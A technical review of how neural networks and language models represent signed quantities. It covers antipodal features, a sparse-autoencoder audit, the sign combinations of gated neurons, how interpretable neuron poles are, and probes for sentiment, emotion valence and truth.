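Opposite directions can also appear when no signed quantity exists. Elhage and colleagues studied the simplest case, a network that has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, as one number and then recover both. Each feature is either absent (zero) or present with a strength between 0 and 1. One solution is to write the features in opposite directions:

h = x₁ − x₂

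The network then reads x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number h | x₁ as read | x₂ as read | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When both are present, the output for the weaker feature is zero and the output for the stronger one is reduced by the weaker one's value, so the total squared error is twice the square of the weaker feature. In the last row, the two features have equal strength, so the output is the same as when neither is present.

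Without the ReLU, 0.8 of x₁ alone would also read as −0.8 of x₂. The two features must also point in opposite directions, because if they pointed the same way, the false reading of x₂ would be +0.8, and a ReLU does not remove positive errors.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and each is present with probability p, with all strengths between 0 and 1 equally likely. Sharing the line gives an expected error of p²/3. Storing only one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives p/3 − p²/4, so sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. At p = 0.2, the error is 0.013 with sharing and 0.057 without. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16 per cent, because sharing also adds error to the more important feature.

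Elhage and colleagues found that networks switched abruptly between these solutions as the features became rarer or changed in importance. Antipodal pairs also appeared in larger networks. When the researchers trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed close to one half over a wide range of sparsity, as expected if two features share each dimension. When features were rarer still, the networks packed them more tightly, in arrangements such as pentagons (five features in two dimensions), where no feature has an exact opposite. A model with very rare features will therefore not necessarily contain many antipodal pairs. The researchers stress that it is uncertain how well these results carry over to large models.

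Features that never occur together are especially suited to opposite directions on the same line. Elhage and colleagues tested this in networks with two dimensions, using two pairs of features. At most one feature in each pair could be present at a time. The networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, an arrangement that causes errors only when both are present. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, or side by side when the network lacked room for that.

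Given this result, related meanings stored in opposite directions are weaker evidence for a signed quantity than they seem. French and German rarely occur in the same sentence, so a network could save space by storing "French" and "German" in opposite directions. Someone reading the labels might see a language axis, although German is not the negative of French, and English is not halfway between them.

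The two halves of a real signed quantity also never occur together, since f₊ and f₋ cannot both be above zero. If a network stored them as separate features in opposite directions, the stored number would be f₊ − f₋, which is x, so the activations would be identical to those of a network that stored x as a single signed number. We could tell the two networks apart only by checking whether later layers use x as one number or rectify each side and use it separately.

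Researchers can test whether opposite directions represent unrelated features or a signed quantity, because unrelated features can sometimes both be present, and then they cancel. In the earlier example, a contract that includes a recipe should make the model behave as if it had partly missed both. This can't happen with a signed quantity, because nothing can be both above and below its reference value. A mixed review comes close, but a coefficient near zero would correctly describe its overall opinion.

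### One latent counted as two features

Researchers often test SAEs on small networks whose true features they know. They count a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction is close enough to it. They usually measure closeness by the absolute value of the cosine, so a cosine of −1 counts as a perfect match. Bal's July 2026 audit shows how this goes wrong when two features form an antipodal pair.

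Bal trained a network to store 32 independent features in 8 dimensions, with each feature absent 95 per cent of the time. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, including a good one with K = 4 and a deliberately poor one with K = 13. A feature counted as recovered if its best match had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90.

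For each recovered feature, Bal generated 500 inputs in which only that feature was present and checked whether the matching latent became active. If it never did, Bal called the match causally inert, since switching off a latent that is already at zero has no effect. The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matches were inert. The poor SAE recovered 18, and 3 of those matches were inert. All five inert matches involved a feature that was one half of an antipodal pair.

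Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998, and latent 78 of the good SAE was the best match for both. The latent was active on every input that contained feature 1, and switching it off reduced the network's output for that feature by 535 times the average change in the other outputs. It was never active for feature 8, because its input was negative and the ReLU set its output to zero. Its absolute cosine with feature 8 was still 0.9997, so the test counted feature 8 as recovered. The same thing happened with another pair, so the 22 recovered features in the good SAE corresponded to only 20 latents.

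Bal also forced latent 78 to take a negative value, which it could never do in normal use. This raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The latent could therefore produce feature 8 but not detect it. The decoder multiplies the latent's direction by whatever number it receives, so a negative number reverses the direction.

Bal infers that the SAE learned only one latent for each shared line, and that features like number 8 can therefore be steered but not monitored. The matches alone do not establish that each line has only one latent, because the search returned only the latent with the highest absolute cosine. It would have missed a second latent pointing towards feature 8 if that latent's cosine was even slightly lower, say 0.999, than the absolute cosine of latent 78. The SAE must also use something other than latent 78 to reconstruct feature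 8, since latent 78 is inactive when that feature appears alone. Feature 8 may well have had its own working latent, and a search with signed cosines would show whether it did.

The five cases also involve only three different antipodal pairs, all from one small network, because two of the pairs appeared in both SAEs. On a Windows computer, tiny rounding differences produced one more inert match in the poor SAE, with a cosine of 0.924, and it did not involve an antipodal pair. The much higher figure of 77 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were inert, but the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold.

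The audit still clearly shows the risk of merging opposite features. Features 1 and 8 have a cosine as close to −1 as the two sides of any real signed quantity, but Bal generated them independently, so they are not two sides of one quantity. A tool that ignores the sign merges them automatically. Bal's software avoids this by recording the sign of each match separately. It also lets several features match the same latent, so a user can see when two features depend on one direction.

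Bal found similar collisions in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One latent was the closest match for 8 of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative ones for others. Bal could trace each collision in the small network to an antipodal pair because the true features were known. GPT-2's true features are not known, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from 16 example prompts. The GPT-2 collisions could therefore come from antipodal features, poor estimates of the directions, or a latent that responds to many unrelated things.

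## What the neurons of trained networks do with each sign

ReLU neurons, like the retina, cannot produce negative outputs. Some early image networks learned a solution similar to the retina's, using pairs of filters that respond to opposite patterns. The gated neurons in most current language models can add their output vector at one token and subtract it at the next. Recent studies describe what each sign does in many of these neurons, but provide little information about whether a neuron's two signs have opposite meanings.

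### Opposite filters in image networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds strongly where the image matches its pattern, and a ReLU then sets negative responses to zero. In 2016 Wenling Shang, Kihyuk Sohn, Diogo Almeida and Honglak Lee found that many first-layer filters in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, came in pairs of opposite phase, such as two striped patterns with the light and dark bands swapped.

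The team measured the pairing by finding each filter's most opposite partner in the same layer. If φᵢ is the filter's list of weights, the measure is

μᵢ = the lowest value of cos(φᵢ, φⱼ) over all other filters φⱼ

A filter with an exact opposite has μ = −1. Random filters score slightly below zero, because the lowest of many small cosines is usually negative. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each, and random filters of that size would average about −0.13. The trained first-layer filters scored far lower than random ones, but scores in later layers were closer to those of random filters. This is probably because early filters detect edges, and dark-to-light edges are about as common as light-to-dark ones. Later filters respond to things like wheels and faces, which have no natural opposite.

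Shang and colleagues concluded that the first layers were learning the same pattern twice to keep both signs of its response. They designed CReLU (concatenated ReLU), an activation function that outputs both halves of the rectified split, f₊ and f₋, so a single filter can keep both signs. Networks with CReLU classified images more accurately with fewer trainable weights. This supports the idea that the paired filters carried two halves of one signed response, but it does not show that later layers used the response as one number, because they receive the halves separately and can weight them differently.

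In 2019, Ethan Harris, Daniela Mihai and Jonathon Hare used methods from physiology to look for opponency in single units. They showed their networks colours and striped patterns and classed a unit as opponent if some stimuli raised its response above a baseline and others lowered it below. They found units that resembled the single-opponent cells of early vision, which compare colours, and double-opponent cells, which compare both colours and neighbouring places. Some of their networks had a narrow layer that imitated the limited capacity of the optic nerve. In these networks too, opponency was concentrated near the input. In a later paper, they reported that almost all units in the narrow layer were opponent for both space and colour, while units in the next layer were not.

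### Four sign combinations in one gated neuron

A SwiGLU neuron reads the residual stream with two weight vectors, usually called gate and up. If h is the residual-stream vector after the model has normalized it, the neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g) × u,  where g = gate · h and u = up · h

and adds activation × w to the stream, where w is its fixed output vector. The smooth function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. In between, it dips below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28 at g ≈ −1.28. The activation can therefore be positive or negative in two ways each.

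| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | 5.28w |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | −5.28w |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | −0.81w |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 0.81w |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the sign of u decides whether the neuron adds or subtracts w. In the last two the gate is nearly closed, and the effect of u's sign is reversed. This effect is weaker because a negative g limits the activation to at most 0.28 times the size of u, but it can still be considerable if u is large.

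Whether an activation is called "positive" or "negative" is also partly a matter of convention. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out that reversing the signs of both up and w flips the sign of every activation but leaves the vector that reaches the residual stream unchanged. A pole's sign can therefore be interpreted only together with the direction of w.

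The same paper classifies neurons by how their three weight vectors line up, and one of its classes comes close to handling a signed quantity. In a "conditional enrichment" neuron, up and w point the same way and gate is perpendicular to both. Suppose that up and w correspond to the token "review", and gate to a prediction that a verb comes next. The neuron then makes a positive "review" component more positive and a negative one more negative, but only when the model predicts a verb. A "conditional depletion" neuron has up and w in opposite directions, so it pushes the component towards zero from either side. Across 12 models, neurons that strengthen what they read were more common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended towards neurons that weaken it. These classes are based on the weights alone, though, and a cosine of 0.5 was enough for two vectors to count as aligned.

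A neuron's weights can be a poor guide to what it does on real text. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects text examples separately for each of the four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in its last layer. The neuron's w closely matches the token "again", while its gate and up vectors both match "minus again". Its activation was negative on two-thirds of tokens, although the gate and up vectors are so similar that one would expect g and u to have the same sign, and the activation to be positive, on most tokens.

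| Gate | Up | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | 67.7% | lowers it | next token is usually an adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| − | − | 17.3% | raises it | "again" is often the right next token, for example after "once" |
| + | + | rest, together with the row below | raises it | no obvious pattern |
| − | + | rest, together with the row above | lowers it | no obvious pattern |

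Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious link between the adverbs in the first row and "again". The neuron may help to rule out "again" where a different adverb fits better.

The clearest examples come from the second row, where both inputs are negative. These activations are positive but weak, so a list of the neuron's strongest positive activations would consist of third-row cases and make the positive pole look meaningless. The positive pole covers two situations that have little in common except the sign of the inputs' product. An interpretability tool that describes each pole separately improves on one that describes only positive activations, but some neurons require distinctions within a pole as well.

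### Small negative gate values and grammar

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* shows that models depend on the two combinations with a negative gate, even though engineers chose the smooth function that allows these combinations because it makes training easier. Linghao Kong and colleagues replaced g with max(g, 0) in selected neurons, which sets the activation to zero whenever the gate is negative and changes nothing otherwise. They selected the neurons whose values of g across ordinary text were furthest from a bell curve, and call them Wasserstein neurons after the distance measure they used.

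Altering 2 per cent of neurons in this way doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and altering 5 per cent doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Altering the same number of random neurons did much less damage. In a stricter comparison, Kong and colleagues altered enough of the least unusual neurons to raise perplexity as much as altering 1 per cent of the Wasserstein neurons did. That took roughly half of the neurons in Mistral, a third or more in Llama and a fifth in Qwen. This hardly changed the models' scores on grammar tests, whereas altering the Wasserstein neurons lowered them sharply. The added errors in Llama fell on punctuation and words such as determiners and auxiliaries, rather than on nouns and verbs. The early layers were the most sensitive.

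Negative values in these neurons do not seem to represent the opposite of what positive values represent. In Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model whose neurons have no separate gate, Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs but which one neuron mapped to very different values. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both values were negative, one slightly and one strongly. The neuron separated "for" from "the" this way.

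Pythia's activation function, GELU, preserves such differences between negative inputs. It turns an input of −0.7 into about −0.17 but an input of −3 into about −0.004, so a mildly negative input has an effect and a strongly negative one has almost none. A ReLU would turn both into zero. For this neuron, the useful distinction is between two negative values, and zero does not separate one meaning from another. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were more common, although the alteration harmed grammar most in the layers with more pairs of negative values.

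A negative input to the activation function is therefore different from a negative pole. In Pythia, a negative input always produces a negative activation, but in a gated neuron the activation can have either sign, depending on u. Setting negative inputs to zero in a gated neuron removes weak activations from both poles. The grammar experiments show that these weak activations matter but cannot show what each pole means.

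### Counting the jobs of each pole

Researchers have become interested in individual neurons again, partly because neurons turned out to describe a model's computation compactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In the new audits, about another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Earlier estimates were far less favourable. He recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

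Cammarata describes these figures as preliminary and says they depend on several thresholds, including how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and including the weak responses makes the neuron look less specialized. Errors in the tools can have the same effect. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the word "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

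If 90 per cent of all poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole. The share is 80 per cent if the poles without one main job all belong to different neurons, and 90 per cent if they always occur in pairs on the same neuron. This estimate does not show how a neuron's two jobs are related.

Tigges and colleagues tested a different aspect of cleanness in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's important activations by the other neurons involved, and found that most neurons had either a single group or one dominant group. Using a written description of a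 neuron, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

Removing weak activations does harm that the rise in loss does not fully measure. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where g and u are both negative, as in the last row of the numerical table above. These activations are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest ones tends to discard them. This fits with the "again" neuron and the grammar experiments, where weak activations behind a nearly closed gate were also useful.

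*LLMs are not already clean*, the reply by inneratom-ai, applied the same test to 23 open models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Within a model family, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
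| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also recalculated the share of neurons kept in the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. They had left untouched one expert that processes every token. Including that expert's neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8 per cent to about 18 per cent, although ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12 per cent.

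These results weaken the claim that a person could inspect a large model's neurons to see what it is doing at a given token, since nobody can inspect 286,000 of them. They do not contradict Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use that many neurons even if each had one clear function at each pole. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure in a separate labelling study.

The reply also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons inside an expert looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. A pole might therefore seem to have one job partly because its neuron receives only a narrow range of text. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied,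 whose router depends less on token identity. The concern does not apply to Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which makes single predictions easier to explain. But an activation has only one sign at any one token, so the two poles can never contribute at once. The test therefore can't detect a neuron that promotes text about contracts at one pole and text about recipes at the other.

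### Whether the two poles are opposites

In one sense, a neuron's poles are always exact opposites. Near the end of the model, adding a·w to the residual stream changes the score of token t by about a(w · vₜ), where vₜ is the vector the model uses to compute that token's score. Reversing the sign of a reverses each of these changes, so one pole suppresses the tokens that the other promotes.

The tokens a neuron promotes and the tokens it suppresses need not be opposite in meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives examples of both groups. Its method, ROTATE, needs only the model's weights. It starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby direction that gives a few tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near zero. It then hides those tokens and searches again, so each round finds a different component.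 One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B responds to words about riding. Its output vector suppresses "ride" and "bike" but promotes "mother" and "parent". A negative activation would reverse these effects, though riding and parenthood aren't opposites.

Another neuron in the same layer has poles that are related but not opposite. Its positive activations promote words such as "negative" and "positive", and its negative activations promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Both poles have something to do with negation or contrast, but the antonyms "negative" and "positive" are at the same pole.

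Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They treat the gate vector as determining whether the neuron fires and the up vector as determining the sign, so each description combines all the gate components with the up components for one sign. To choose this design, they had a language model judge which of several descriptions best explained real activations of 20 neurons. For positive activations, the description limited to one sign won 78 per cent of its comparisons, and the one that mixed both signs won 35 per cent. For negative activations, the figures were 58 and 38 per cent.

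This is modest evidence that a neuron's poles usually need different descriptions. It does not show whether the poles represent opposites or unrelated concepts, since "hot" and "cold" would need separate descriptions just as "contracts" and "recipes" would. The design also relies on the gate being open whenever the activation matters, so it would assign the "again" neuron's best examples to the wrong sign.

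Some neurons may have only one pole worth describing. One example is Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, which promotes that token by adding −w. Its activations are negative whenever the gate is open, and the positive ones come from the weaker double-negative combination. Reversing the signs of its up and output vectors would make it promote "John" with positive activations without changing what the model computes. The negative sign is therefore an accident of training and does not mean that "John" is the opposite of some other concept. Much past work relied on automated descriptions of when neurons fire, and the one for this neuron does not mention John.

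Experimenters can also test whether a neuron's two signs represent opposites by forcing it to the other sign and looking at the result. In a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids instead of text, reversing a neuron associated with low values of a property produced proteins with high values for some properties but not for others. Such changes are easier to judge in proteins than in the meanings of words because the properties can be calculated.

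Nobody seems to have measured how often the two poles of a language model's neurons have opposite meanings, but some of the data already exist. *Neuron Persona Library* took each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, added a large positive or negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 per cent of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When one neuron was pushed upwards, it said it was a smallpox virus. Comparing the upward and downward replies for each neuron would be a start, but a single question reveals little about most neurons, and many may never reach such extreme values in ordinary use. About a third of the replies under strong pushes also changed when they were processed in different batches.

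Researchers could run a better test with the method that Gondur and colleagues used on V4 neurons. They could take language-model neurons with similar positive poles and check whether their negative poles are more alike than those of randomly chosen neurons. They would have to compare the texts at each pole, because two neurons with similar output vectors automatically promote similar tokens at both poles.

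## Probes for quantities with a sign: sentiment, truth and value

Researchers who start from a neuron have to work out what its two signs mean. They can instead start from a quantity that people already treat as signed, such as how favourable a review is, and look for it in the model's activations. They usually do this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples that estimates the quantity from an activation vector. Researchers have used probes to find directions for sentiment, truth and several other quantities. But one of the most common kinds of probe returns a single line however the model represents the quantity, so finding a line is weak evidence that the model uses one.

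### What a difference in means can detect

A difference-in-means probe needs two sets of texts, one for each pole. The researcher averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a text with activation vector h is the dot product θ · h. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer this method to logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best separates the two sets. If a second feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap, and that direction may no longer point along the feature of interest.

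The probe subtracts one average from the other, so it finds an axis whenever the two averages differ, even if the model stores favourable and hostile opinions as separate features in perpendicular directions. For example, if favourable texts average (2, 0) and hostile ones average (0, 2), then θ = (2, 0) − (0, 2) = (2, −2).

| Text | Favourable feature | Hostile feature | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
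| Favourable | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Hostile | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The probe separates favourable from hostile texts perfectly and scores neutral ones at zero, although the model has no signed axis. Because its scores are proportional to f₊ − f₋, they could also match human ratings perfectly.

Changing the activations along θ can be just as misleading. Subtracting θ from a favourable text changes its activations from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the same as those of a hostile text. Subtracting half of θ is more informative because it gives (1, 1), a weakly mixed text, whereas the halfway point on a signed line would be neutral.

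### Testing each pole against neutral text

Neutral examples can distinguish the two arrangements. With μ₀ for their average, the researcher computes one difference for each pole:

d₊ = μ₊ − μ₀  and  d₋ = μ₋ − μ₀

If the model uses one line through a neutral point, d₊ and d₋ have a cosine of −1. In the example above, the cosine is 0. In general, if the poles are a distance 2s apart and the neutral average lies a distance m to the side of their midpoint, the cosine is (m² − s²)/(m² + s²). For example, it is −0.6 when m is half of s.

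A related test is to fit a probe to favourable and neutral texts only, then apply it to hostile ones. If the model represents sentiment along a single signed line, hostile texts should score below neutral ones. In the example, they score 0, the same as neutral texts.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, contrast "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" and with the neutral "This film lasts two hours". The neutral sentence states a fact instead of an opinion, and that difference alone could move it off the line. Sampling error in the neutral mean, μ₀, also enters both differences with the same sign and makes them look less opposed than they are, so each difference should use a separate half of the neutral texts.

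The cosine between two probes can also be misleading, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cosine between two truth probes correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well a probe worked on the other's task. A cosine corrected for the uneven variation predicted this almost perfectly. A probe's scores on new texts are therefore worth checking along with its direction.

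### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They wrote film reviews from a template, varying only the adjective and verb, and used five methods to find a sentiment direction. In GPT-2 small, the pairwise cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The team also scored tokens from web pages and asked GPT-4 to label the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. The labels agreed with the difference-in-means direction 80 per cent of the time. Tokens near the middle were mostly neutral.

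To test whether the models used the direction, the team took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component of their activations along that direction. They recorded how often this reversed Pythia-1.4B's prediction. One of the directions came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction to change the model's output.

| Direction | Template reviews reversed | Real film reviews reversed |
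|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 82% | 17% |
| DAS, one dimension | 100% | 54% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 96% | 39% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Extra dimensions did not help, perhaps because they fitted quirks of the template. On real reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

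A word's position along the direction also depended on context. In GPT-2 small, when a sentence negated a word such as "doubt", as in "Don't doubt it," the word moved from the negative side in an early layer to the positive side in a later one.

These experiments are good evidence that models use an axis to choose between positive and negative words, but they do not rule out two one-sided features, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledged. The team had also found a direction for "valenced words", meaning words with either kind of sentiment. If v is that direction and s is the sentiment direction, then v + s represents positive sentiment and v − s represents negative sentiment. The same plane can therefore be described as two one-sided features or as a signed axis plus an axis for strength, and the team concluded that the distinction was not well-defined. That choice is arbitrary, but both descriptions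 need two dimensions, whereas a single signed quantity needs only one. Neutral texts can show whether a model uses one dimension or two.

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, ran such a comparison on a model that turns each sentence into one vector. They used human-rated Facebook posts, literary works, and a mixed collection of letters, blogs and other writing. The positive–negative direction transferred well between collections, correlating with the ratings at 0.64 to 0.70. But the neutral average lay to one side of the line, and the literary sentences formed a banana-shaped curve. The literary collection combines hymns, fairy tales, Sylvia Plath's poems and Ernest Hemingway's prose, so differences in genre could explain some of the curve.

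Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote sentences on matched topics and, in five language models, moved the activations the same distance along two directions, positive minus negative and positive minus neutral. They measured the effect with a classifier trained to distinguish positive from negative. The first direction moved the average score by 0.294 and the second by 0.055. If the neutral average lay on the line between the positive and negative averages, the two directions would be identical and so would their effects.

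Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also used conceptors, filters that keep several directions to different degrees, to strengthen whichever pole a text already expressed. Filters fitted to positive and negative texts strengthened both poles in all 30 test conditions, while those fitted to positive and neutral texts did so in only 7. The difference between positive and neutral texts was therefore not enough to find the negative pole. These results combine sentiment with political stance and expressions of depression, so the representation of sentiment alone could be closer to a line.

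Even when there are no neutral texts, a single direction misses much of the difference between positive and negative versions of a sentence. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote good and bad outcomes for 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, in several tones and for several audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But for a typical pair of sentences, this shared direction accounted for 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

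Some of the remainder depended on tone and audience. Du and colleagues steered Llama with the tone components that remained after removing the shared direction. Judges preferred the steered text for the intended tone in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and 98.7 per cent of outputs kept the requested sentiment.

One signed axis therefore describes the difference between positive and negative text well, but covering neutral text too seems to require at least two dimensions.

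### Emotion and valence

Emotions allow a finer test than reviews because there are many of them. Psychologists often describe them by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the main axes of variation among the resulting vectors correspond to valence and arousal.

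The vectors also affected the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

Subtracting the average over all emotions has the same limitation as a difference in means. If there were only two emotions, it would make their vectors exact opposites regardless of how the model stored them. The distortion would be tiny with 171 unrelated emotions, but if the emotions fall into a pleasant group and an unpleasant group of equal size, the two group averages are again exact opposites. Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral transcripts to remove unrelated variation from the vectors, not to set their zero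 point. A more direct test would be to subtract the "hostile" vector and see whether the model's preferences rise as they do with "blissful".

Researchers can also find valence without contrasting positive with negative. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) averages the activations for each of nine emotions and finds the direction along which these averages vary most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction ranked a positive sentence above a negative one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that, in six model variants, emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.71 to 0.78. The correlation was already about 0.5 in the token vectors that the model looks up before its first layer.

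Valence is best described as one signed axis of a curved or circular arrangement of emotions. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a circle, with joy opposite sadness on one axis and excited or angry states opposite calmer ones on the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a nonlinear structure that agrees with psychological models.

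Arousal may also help explain why neutral text lies off the line for sentiment. Delighted and furious reviews are both more intense than a factual one, so both would shift from neutral in the same direction for arousal, as well as in opposite directions for sentiment.

### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark studied how three sizes of LLaMA-2 represent truth, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." True and false statements on one topic separated clearly along a line, but that line could point in a different direction for statements with "not". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then similar in later layers.

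To test the effect on behaviour, Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted a probe's direction after a statement about a Spanish word and asked the model whether the statement was true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a genuine true one, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Probe and training texts | False to true | True to false |
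|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, plain and negated statements about cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The last probe was trained on text that was neither true nor false, and it did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Its direction still had a large effect on the model's answers, so such an effect does not establish what a direction represents.

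In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the trouble with negation by describing each activation as a topic average plus a general truth direction t_G and a second direction t_P that reverses when the statement contains "not". Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

| Statement | Position relative to the topic average |
|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | t_G + t_P |
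| Riga is in Estonia (false) | −t_G − t_P |
| Riga is not in Estonia (true) | t_G − t_P |
| Riga is not in Latvia (false) | −t_G + t_P |

A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P have equal lengths, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it classifies them backwards. The changes that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers would follow if t_P were longer in early layers and t_G were longer in later ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10 per cent, but by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

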